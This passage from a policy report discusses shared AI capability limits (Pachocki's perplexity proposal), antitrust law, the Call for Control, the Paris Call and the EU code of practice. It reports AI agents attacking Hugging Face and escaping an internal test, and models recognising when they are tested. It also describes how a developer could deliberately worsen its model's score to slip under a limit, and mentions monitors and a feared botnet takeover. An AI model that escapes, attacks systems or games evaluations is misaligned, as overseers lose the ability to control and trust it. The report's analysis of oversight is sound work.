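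There is better evidence that certification prepared the way for laws. Meidinger (2006), in *The Administrative Law of Global Private-Public Regulation*, wrote that the schemes were voluntary in name but becoming mandatory in practice, and gradually connecting with government programmes. Mexico's environment ministry promoted FSC certification because it lacked the money and staff to enforce its own rules. By the time the EU began to regulate timber, auditors and traders had been tracing wood for years. Under the Deforestation Regulation, importers may use a certificate as supporting evidence but remain legally responsible for their own checks.

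Preparation took a long time, however. The EU adopted its illegal timber regulation 18 years after Rio and its deforestation regulation 31 years after, and forests kept shrinking in the meantime.

### What carries over to AI

AI companies' frameworks share the FSC's worst weakness, poor coverage where the danger is greatest, because several developers of open-weight models have no framework. The Mexican study is also a reason not to credit a framework with all the good behaviour of the company that wrote it. Anthropic, for example, might well have filtered biology questions without a published policy.

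AI has only a partial counterpart to forestry's rival standards. Competition improved forestry standards because environmental groups had their own demanding label, which buyers could ask for and companies could adopt. No AI company can be certified against an equally demanding standard written jointly with its critics. The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI grade the companies from outside, but a company loses nothing obvious by scoring badly. An AI equivalent of the FSC would give researchers, campaigners and developers equal votes on thresholds. The Chilean results suggest that this would be worth trying, but they cannot show that it would work.

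The main problem for AI certification would be finding buyers to insist on it. In forestry, Home Depot could tell two Chilean companies what its customers expected. A hospital or a bank might prefer a certified AI model, but would gain little from a safeguard against biological weapons. The biggest customers can also push against safeguards, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

The kind of harm matters even more. Forest loss happens gradually, satellites record it, and a scheme that prevents a tenth of it saves a tenth of the trees that would have been lost. Cutting the number of AI models that would help with a biological weapon by a tenth might make no difference, because an attacker needs only one. Governments had decades to notice that certification was not enough for forests, but a pandemic started with the help of an AI model could do most of its damage before anyone had compared certified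 companies with the rest.

Import rules are the most useful part of the precedent. The EU did not need Brazil's or Indonesia's consent to set conditions for selling beef and palm oil in Europe. A large market could similarly refuse AI services from developers that ignore a common prohibition, as the Beijing scientists proposed. This would be harder to enforce than rules on timber, because European users can download a model file from a foreign server without it passing through customs. Import rules would also do nothing about what a foreign government does with AI at home.

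## Proposals for capability limits shared by all frontier companies

When every company sets its own threshold, one careless release can free others to do the same. To prevent this, several people who run frontier companies proposed in 2026 that the companies set one limit together. A letter, several essays and two posts from OpenAI have developed the idea, but none of them contains a shared limit that a company could already break.

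### The employees' letter and Amodei's September essay

OpenAI had floated a similar idea in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested that developers might collectively agree to cap how much frontier AI improves each year, with a new organisation to back the agreement. It also predicted that the largest projects would eventually need an international authority, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect systems and require audits.

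In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Dario Amodei, asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics quickly accused the signatories of virtue signalling, naivety about China and trying to capture their regulators. Critics pointed out that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

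According to the newsletter, all these criticisms have merit, and the last is the most awkward. The usual reply is that a company that stops alone only changes who is in front. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts that Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Still, people who build the models were asking states for something that would be unnecessary if companies' own thresholds could replace international red lines.

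Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September that he now wanted a slowdown because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He had seen little sense in the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023. The models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models have faults that researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

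Amodei proposed three steps:

- *Embedded evaluators.* Each company gives outside experts continuing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support.
- *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

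Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary on the essay.

### Pachocki's limit on perplexity

Companies need a shared measure of the rate of progress before they can limit it together. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one on 22 November in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

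In pretraining, a model learns to predict text one token at a time. A token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one. At every position in a test passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a 90% chance, the loss is 0.11 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. At 50% it is 0.69 nats, and at 10% it is 2.30.

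Researchers average these losses over the whole passage to get the log-perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of that average:

perplexity = exp(total loss ÷ number of tokens)

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a capability limit would be a minimum score for every developer's models.

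OpenAI tests its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of their training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table gives Pachocki's approximate figures, converted to perplexity assuming he uses natural logarithms, as is normal in the field.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
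|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further "transformative capabilities", as yet unknown |

Pachocki argues that this number has stayed informative while ordinary tests have not. Researchers would learn little about GPT-2 from most modern benchmarks, and GPT-4 scored near the maximum on the benchmarks of GPT-2's day. Nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which score, but new abilities kept appearing as the score fell.

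Perplexity also measures progress whether people or AI systems did the research, whereas Anthropic has repeatedly had to redefine its threshold for automated research. A developer can simply measure loss throughout pretraining, so it could stop before a model reached an agreed score. OpenAI, by contrast, discovered what Astra could do to other people's software by testing a model it had already built.

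Pachocki mainly fears that AI will start making discoveries about pretraining. When OpenAI gave it open mathematical problems, the model that scored 0.76 solved one after another. He thinks a similar run of discoveries about pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. OpenAI's scores already improved steeply in 2026, but he attributes that mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation.

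He therefore proposes a first common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects today's ways of checking alignment to work less well as models improve, partly because the models will more often recognise when they are being tested.

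Pachocki expects the next important abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not propose that window as the limit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he set neither a first limit nor a date. If developers chose the window, they would have little room left, because its top is 0.06 below the model that excelled at mathematics, a smaller step than the 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

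### Same prediction, different score

On the day Pachocki's post appeared, LessWrong user Davidmanheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. This lowers the perplexity of Anthropic's models without making them better at predicting text.

Suppose two models read the same 5,000-byte passage, where a byte is roughly one character of English text or code. Each model's losses add up to 900 nats. This total reflects the probability the model gave the whole passage, so the two models predicted it equally well. Model X splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and Model Y into 1,800.

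| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 900 nats | 900 nats |
| Tokens | 1,300 | 1,800 |
| Log-perplexity | 900 ÷ 1,300 = 0.69 | 900 ÷ 1,800 = 0.50 |
| Perplexity | 2.0 | 1.65 |
| Loss per byte | 900 ÷ 5,000 = 0.18 nats | 900 ÷ 5,000 = 0.18 nats |

With a limit of 0.68, Model X could go on sale, while Model Y's developer would have had to stop long before. Dividing by bytes, which are the same for everyone, removes the difference. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that Pachocki was not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They were right about the adjustment. Davidmanheim still thought a company seeking a common rule should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule was unfair to them.

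Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, replied to Pachocki by reporting a log-perplexity of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reproduces his statement. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft splits text the way OpenAI does and had permission to use OpenAI's test passage. Suleyman called this a special case and suggested that other companies might need to report bits per byte, which is the loss per byte measured in bits.

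Even with a different unit, the companies would need to agree on which text to use. OpenAI's own code is an odd choice for a common test, because a company that trains on more code would score better without being more capable in general. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3. An independent evaluator could assemble a mixture of recent writing and code, keep it secret, and run the test itself. Companies would have to trust the evaluator with unreleased models, as some have begun to do.

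Anthropic may have stayed silent for legal reasons. It listed its shares on 19 November, and Mowshowitz notes that American securities rules put it in a quiet period until 14 December. He adds that publishing a new figure could expose it to claims that its prospectus had left something out. He and Ajeya Cotra of METR want every frontier company to publish its scores. Even if outsiders can't compare scores between companies, each company's scores would show how fast it is improving.

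### What a low score leaves out

Perplexity measures only pretraining. Pachocki lists this as one of its drawbacks, because training a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz observes that on OpenAI's graph GPT-5.2 scores little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved until late 2025. The comparison is a little uncertain because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4 and may not have corrected for this.

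Equal improvements in the score may also not be equal gains in ability. Even a perfect model could not predict text with certainty, so there is a lowest possible loss, but nobody knows what it is. If it were 0.60, an improvement from 0.99 to 0.97 would remove about 5% of the avoidable loss, while one from 0.70 to 0.68 would remove 20%. An error of 0.02 in the limit would therefore matter much more at low losses, where Pachocki expects the danger.

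A shared limit would also give companies a reason to score badly. Suppose models must have an average loss of at least 0.70 nats per token, and a new model scores 0.68. Its developer could train it to mispredict one token in every hundred, in a pattern customers would hardly notice, adding 3 nats of loss each time. The average would rise by 0.03 to 0.71, and the model would pass even though its other predictions were no worse. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks such manipulation would surely be easy. Davidmanheim accepts that a company could do it deliberately but thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to manipulate.

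Stein-Perlman's more basic objection is to capability limits of any kind. Researchers could keep discovering better methods while their companies waited at the limit, and a rival that stole those methods could end the slowdown at once. He would rather cap computing power or require a delay before companies use new models. Amodei's proposal to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research resembles such a delay.

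These objections are strong against a limit based on perplexity alone, which Pachocki did not propose. They are weaker against using perplexity as an early warning alongside tests of what finished models can do. But the more tests a limit includes, the more judgement companies need to apply it, and the further it gets from the simple common number that made perplexity attractive.

### Two answers on 30 November

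Amodei published the second part of his essay on 30 November. A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It has two principles for common standards.

One principle is that there should be limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. OpenAI would keep such limits even for AI that perfectly shares its developers' aims, because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The other principle is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the test to be whether people can monitor the model.

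OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". The phrase makes the two principles look more closely connected than they are. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text and has no agreed human equivalent, so nobody could use a limit on it to determine how far a model had surpassed people. OpenAI writes that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but does not suggest how to decide.

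The post does give a good reason for a shared rule. OpenAI had to decide on its September pause without knowing what its rivals were doing. Anthropic gave similar reasons when it withdrew its pledge to pause. OpenAI has at least published figures that help its competitors judge where it stands.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei wants a law that would let regulators block inadequately protected models at "certain capability thresholds". According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and government agencies or testers they license would examine the model.

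Anthropic was founded on the idea that good practices spread without compulsion. Amodei, its chief executive, describes asking recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which Anthropic practice had won them over. He says those companies often then took more interest in that practice. He still believes in this "race to the top", but he now thinks voluntary action will not be enough, even though Anthropic has gained from its reputation for caution.

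Anthropic was more guarded in its prospectus, where it told investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as Mowshowitz quotes it. Within two weeks of the listing, Amodei announced a delay to the next model.

### What companies would still have to agree

If all leading developers shared one limit, none could change it alone or use a rival's lower standards as a reason to relax its own, as they can with individual company thresholds. But the companies would still set the limit themselves, and they share an interest in not setting it too low.

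OpenAI's proposal also lacks most of what would make a limit effective. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, points out that the proposal contains no number, timetable or means of enforcement and does not mention governments. He adds that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's scores because the test text is private.

Embedded evaluators could do some of the checking. They could run the common test, compare training records with the published score, and look for signs that a developer made its model score badly on purpose. They could also report a breach, but nobody has said what would then happen to the company. In 2023 OpenAI imagined an authority with power over developers, but its November post includes no such authority.

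The rest of the industry would need a reason to join. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost by a site hostile to the slowdown, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The releases show the competition a company would face if it waited alone. They don't contradict Hassabis's support for a coordinated slowdown, since nobody has coordinated one yet.

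Chinese developers are a harder case. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Pachocki's limit would last until researchers reached a monitoring milestone, which might take longer than that. In that case, unless Chinese developers also accepted the limit, the participating companies would have to abandon it within a year or let those developers overtake them.

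### Whether rivals may lawfully agree to slow down

Even willing companies might break American competition law by agreeing to a limit. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification. The standard example is an agreement between rivals to restrict output, and Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a court might treat a coordinated pause as one.

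A safety argument might not help even if a court agreed to weigh it. When an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act. Felstead accepts that judges might be more receptive to a safety argument about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who were not party to any transaction. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that chance against the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from states that need not follow federal policy.

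The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge in court. Separate contracts with one auditor who can order pauses are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. A formal agreement between the companies carries the most risk. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, would also prove to a court that an unlawful agreement existed.

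OpenAI and Microsoft can probably publish their scores without much legal risk, because each acts openly and alone. The risk would be higher if companies promised each other not to cross a score, and adding the verifier and penalty that the November proposals lack would raise it further.

Officials of both parties have been unsympathetic to AI companies' calls for antitrust exemptions. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under Biden, said genuine safety collaboration needs no exemption.

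The two sides partly mean different things by cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that Woodward was alluding to a 2014 policy statement that assures companies they may share technical information about cyber threats. That covers warnings about a new attack, but not necessarily an agreement on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, likewise saw no need for an antitrust waiver for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to *talk* about safety. Companies might also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance.

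The scope of the request also matters. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. That may be true of some companies, but the legal obstacle that Felstead describes would exist even if every company were sincere.

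Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop at specified thresholds, since a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals. This would meet the legal objection, but a state would then be setting the limit, so companies' own thresholds would not be replacing government red lines. The chances of such a law improved a little when Democrats made sweeping gains in November's midterm elections, though The Straits Times expects a clash with Trump, who opposes broad restrictions.

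### Opponents of a slowdown and advocates of a treaty

Some critics think even voluntary limits go too far. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office", after the computer system in the *Terminator* films. As Freedom Bunker reports, he argues that Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control its off switch. He also expects established companies with large legal teams to write the rules and shut others out. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller developer that has published its own framework, objects to rules written under an antitrust waiver by a "small group of commercially aligned companies".

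The complaint that regulation shuts out competitors applies more to mandatory audits and licences than to a capability limit. Audits cost small companies proportionately more, but small companies are nowhere near the limit. A limit would stop the leaders from advancing while others caught up, which is one reason for the leaders to want it to apply to everyone.

According to Alberto, China's state-run Global Times attacked Amodei's September plan as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and keep China out of global governance. Its suspicion is understandable because Amodei wants Chinese cooperation on safety while the United States keeps its export controls on China.

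Fauchet (2026), an engineering professor at Vanderbilt University, supports limits in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* but thinks that voluntary ones "reward whoever ignores them". He wants the leading companies to agree first on limits and how to verify them, and then take the agreement to Washington, Beijing, Brussels and every other capital where companies build advanced AI. He cites nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation probably explains much of that restraint, and a developer that breaks an AI limit faces nothing similar, which weakens the comparison.

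Even so, his order of work is sensible. Companies know how to measure their models, and governments could negotiate more easily over a test that several developers had already run on one another's terms. Pachocki and Suleyman have started work on the test, but governments have not begun negotiating. According to Faisal, the British prime minister Andy Burnham urged governments to commit to human control of AI on the day of the OpenAI and Amodei posts. That principle would still need a numerical limit before anyone could identify a violation.

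## Combining state-agreed prohibitions with company thresholds

Companies know how to measure their models, but only states can compel an unwilling developer, so several proposals give each a role. In most of them, states agree on a short list of prohibitions, and each company sets more detailed thresholds well short of those, so that it has time to react before a model reaches a prohibited line. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar structure. It bans phosgene as a weapon in any amount, but factories must report only if their production exceeds a threshold.

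Governments published two texts in the autumn of 2026 that lean in this direction, and the European Union already runs a partial version.

### Dividing the work

Someone has to define the forbidden outcome, write the test for it, check the result, tell the people who need to know, and impose a consequence. A company with a frontier safety framework now does nearly all of this itself, with some outside help with the checking.

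States have the best claim to define the prohibited outcome, because most of the people at risk are neither customers nor employees of the company. Companies are better placed to write the early tests, since they see a model months before anyone else. The test that decides whether a model has broken the prohibition is harder to assign, because whoever writes it could make it easy enough for every model to pass, which would in effect change the prohibition. A technical body answerable to states would have to be responsible for that test, even if company staff drafted most of it. The company should not choose who checks its model, and governments need to get the result before the model goes on sale.

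Combined designs differ mainly in how much of the rules states would write themselves. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) proposed standard thresholds to governments that would have started from the companies' voluntary frameworks. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would likewise build on company commitments and enforce them. The EU lets each company choose its own levels and gives a regulator the power to object.

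A minimum agreed by states would limit how far competitor clauses can lower companies' standards, but standards could still fall to that minimum. The three imaginary companies with stop levels of 40, 60 and 90 all ended up at 90. If states had banned the release of any model scoring above 70 without working safeguards, Company C could not have released its model at 75, and A and B would have had no such release to follow. But C could still have released an unprotected model at 68, and A and B could then have done the same.

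### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control on 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council's meeting on AI. Støre said they were responding to concerns from people at AI companies (News, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026).

The official text of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. It has 22 signatures because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries, and the list is still open to new names. The United States, China, Britain and France were missing, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel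 à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned France's absence in its headline.

The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, endorsed that idea the same day.

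Convening states is the most original and least developed part of the Call. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the signatories did not specify which thresholds would trigger intervention. If they meant the companies' own thresholds, states would have had two reasons to meet in late 2026. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, and Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research.

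The Astra case shows how much the time available for diplomacy depends on the trigger. OpenAI began releasing the model two days after designating it, which is hardly enough time for diplomats to arrange a meeting. If the trigger had been OpenAI's statement of 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, they would have had 27 days. An early trigger would bring more false alarms, but with a late one, talks would begin only after the model was on sale.

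Using company thresholds as the trigger would also discourage candour. OpenAI applied the Critical label when it could have disputed the meaning of "many". A company that expected the label to bring in foreign ministers might argue harder against applying it, or set its threshold higher. States would therefore need their own threshold for this purpose.

The leaders also did not describe what a meeting could decide. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose board can report a country to the Security Council for breaking its inspection agreement. If an AI institution had the same power, the United States and China could each veto the Council's response, as they can when the nuclear agency reports a country.

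### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

Seven weeks later, Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, and persuaded both companies and governments to sign a declaration. The official copies list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI.

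The leaders of all three extra states were at the meeting, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. These states may have signed late, or a Dutch official may have copied the list of participants. Only the six states on both lists are certain to have signed. The wording also differs, as the Dutch text and the host's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include "verification" among the urgent priorities, while Canada's copy omits the word.

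Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google and Meta did not. Of the six companies behind the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI appear on either list.

The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and a particular focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels, and developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.

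The promise about independent evaluation has more loopholes. Developers support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently allows no independent evaluators could probably sign this promise without changing its practices.

Developers made a firmer promise about shutdown. They committed to build a way to halt any model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. Covering internal use matters because OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test in July. But the signatories didn't agree on any circumstances in which a developer must halt a model, so each company would still rely on its own stop condition, if it has one.

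The words "within their control" also leave out some important cases. Mistral cannot shut down a copy of an open-weight model on someone else's computer, and Anthropic cannot shut down a model it has delivered to the Pentagon. The developers acknowledged the danger of users stripping safeguards from open models but promised nothing specific about it.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, considers the declaration too weak because it sets no shared limits on risk. CeSIA helped launch the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, so anything short of a prohibition would be unlikely to satisfy it, but its criticism is accurate. Companies could evaluate their models with identical tools, publish comparable scores and still disagree completely about which score is too dangerous.

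The signatories committed to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight. If a government wrote a prohibition into its standards, the companies would already have promised to obey it. But the signatories did not settle which nation's authorities count. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the obvious candidate is the United States, which did not sign and publishes no such standards.

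### The EU's code of practice

The European Union has come closest to running a combined system. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that decline, as Meta did when the code came out, must still obey the Act and satisfy the regulator by other means.

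The code's drafters named four dangers that every signatory must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, the company must define measurable risk tiers by what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the level its current model has reached, so that the company can't pass its last threshold without noticing. The company must also add a safety margin, explain why it considers a given tier acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable.

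The highest tier in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had no worked-out standard of safeguards. A regulator with the document could have questioned this gap a year before Astra.

METR hosts a framework in French that shows how a company fills in this outline. It covers the same four dangers, which the EU chose, and describes the weapons risk as expert-level advice that could enable the development and spread of dangerous weapons. For each danger, the company sets its own threshold of unacceptable risk and gives scenarios that could lead to harm.

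Signatories give the regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, their full frameworks and a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on sale. They must also use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for evaluators and found none. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten to report a death. OpenAI would have had five days to report an escape like July's if the escape had caused a serious cybersecurity breach and involved a model covered by the Act.

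Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, demand that they restrict or withdraw a model, and run its own tests. Segerie, the director of CeSIA and one of the Paris Call's critics, lists on his CV a role as an official evaluator of manipulation risks for the AI Office until 2028 (Segerie, 2026), so he is now helping to check companies under the code.

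*We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found "promising advances" in the code's early drafts. The final code addresses several complaints about company frameworks, because someone outside the company reads the unredacted document and can act on it. But it sets no common limit, so two companies can define the unacceptable tier differently for the same danger, and the AI Office has to argue with each about whether its choice is reasonable. The Act bans some uses outright, such as social scoring, but those bans are separate from the code, and none covers help with weapons.

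| Task | Call for Control | Paris Call | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the forbidden outcome | Nobody yet | Nobody | The EU names the dangers, and companies set the levels |
| Write the test | Companies, with coordinated standards | Governments, researchers and developers together | Companies, to the code's requirements |
| Check the result | Independent evaluators, and perhaps a UN institution | Independent evaluators, "as appropriate" | Outside evaluators and the AI Office |
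| Tell someone | Governments share incident reports | Companies and governments share alerts, and publish some results | Companies report to the AI Office |
| Impose a consequence | A meeting of states | None | Fines, restriction or withdrawal |

### A prohibition on help with biological weapons, step by step

None of the three texts includes an outcome that states forbid. Suppose a group of states added one in a single sentence: "No one may release an AI system that gives unauthorised people serious help in making or using a biological weapon."

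The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already requires its members to prohibit and prevent the making of biological weapons on their territory, and Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, requires every state to have laws against terrorists acquiring them. States could agree that these duties extend to releasing such a model, and write that into national law.

The states need to set a numerical limit for "serious help", which they could keep in a technical annex and change without renegotiating the wording of the prohibition. For example, they could define it as raising the share of novices who complete an agreed laboratory exercise by at least 20 percentage points over novices who have only the internet. The exercise would use a harmless microbe and involve skills similar to the dangerous ones. Scientists from the national safety institutes would write it and keep the details secret.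 The developer would have to prove that its system stays below the limit.

The company sets an earlier threshold, at 10 points for the model without any safeguards. Because trials with people are slow, it also runs cheap automated question sets every few weeks during training, and starts a trial if the model scores high on them. If the trial shows 10 points or more, the company adds safeguards, protects the weights against theft and tells its national regulator.

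The company recruits 200 novices and gives half of them the unprotected model. Of those with the model, 38% complete the exercise, compared with 10% of those with only the internet. Because of this difference of 28 percentage points, the company builds filters and runs the trial again with the protected version. This time 22% succeed with the model, which reduces the difference to 12 points.

Twelve is below 20, but a trial with 100 people in each group leaves room for luck. The usual 95% margin of error for the difference is:

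1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 100 + 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.10

The true difference could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 22 points, so the company has not shown that it is below 20. The company can strengthen its filters or run a bigger trial, where four times as many participants would halve the margin of error.

| Version of the model | People in each group | Measured difference | 95% range | May the company release it? |
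|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 100 | 28 points | 17 to 39 | No |
| Protected | 100 | 12 points | 2 to 22 | Not yet |
| Protected | 400 | 12 points | 7 to 17 | Yes, if the independent check agrees |

The first row also determines whether the company may publish the weights. Anyone who downloads them can remove the filters, so the unprotected result applies, and the company may offer this model only as a hosted service. A stricter company might refuse to offer even the hosted service while the protected version was above 10 points, and the prohibition would allow that.

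The regulator picks an independent evaluator and pays it from a fee on all frontier developers, which avoids the conflict of interest that arises when forest owners pay their own auditors. The evaluator runs a smaller version of the company's trial with tasks the company hasn't seen, and spends a few weeks trying to get past the filters. The company must register every trial with the regulator before starting it. Otherwise the company could keep repeating small trials until one came out well by chance.

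The company has five days to tell the regulator that the unprotected model has passed 10 points. The regulator then tells the other member states which company it is and how large the difference was, but not how the model helped. If the company can't show that the protected version is below 20 points, the regulator blocks its release, and the states meet, as the Call for Control proposes. The public learns the result when the model goes on sale, or after 90 days if it doesn't.

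A company that releases a prohibited model faces a fine, an order to withdraw it in every member state and possibly the prosecution of whoever approved the release. If a member's regulator doesn't enforce the prohibition, the other members can demand an explanation, ask to send an evaluator and, as a last resort, refuse models from that country.

The numbers are invented, and real trials are messier. A short exercise might miss what novices learn slowly over months, and success with a harmless microbe is imperfect evidence that someone could succeed with a dangerous one. Testing 800 people at $5,000 each would cost $4 million. A frontier company can afford that but most universities can't, so a sensible system would exempt models that score low on the automated questions.

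The prohibition also covers only release. Someone could still steal the unprotected model from the company's servers, or an employee could misuse it there. Company thresholds, which trigger security measures before release, would have to address both risks.

### A limit set by the least willing state

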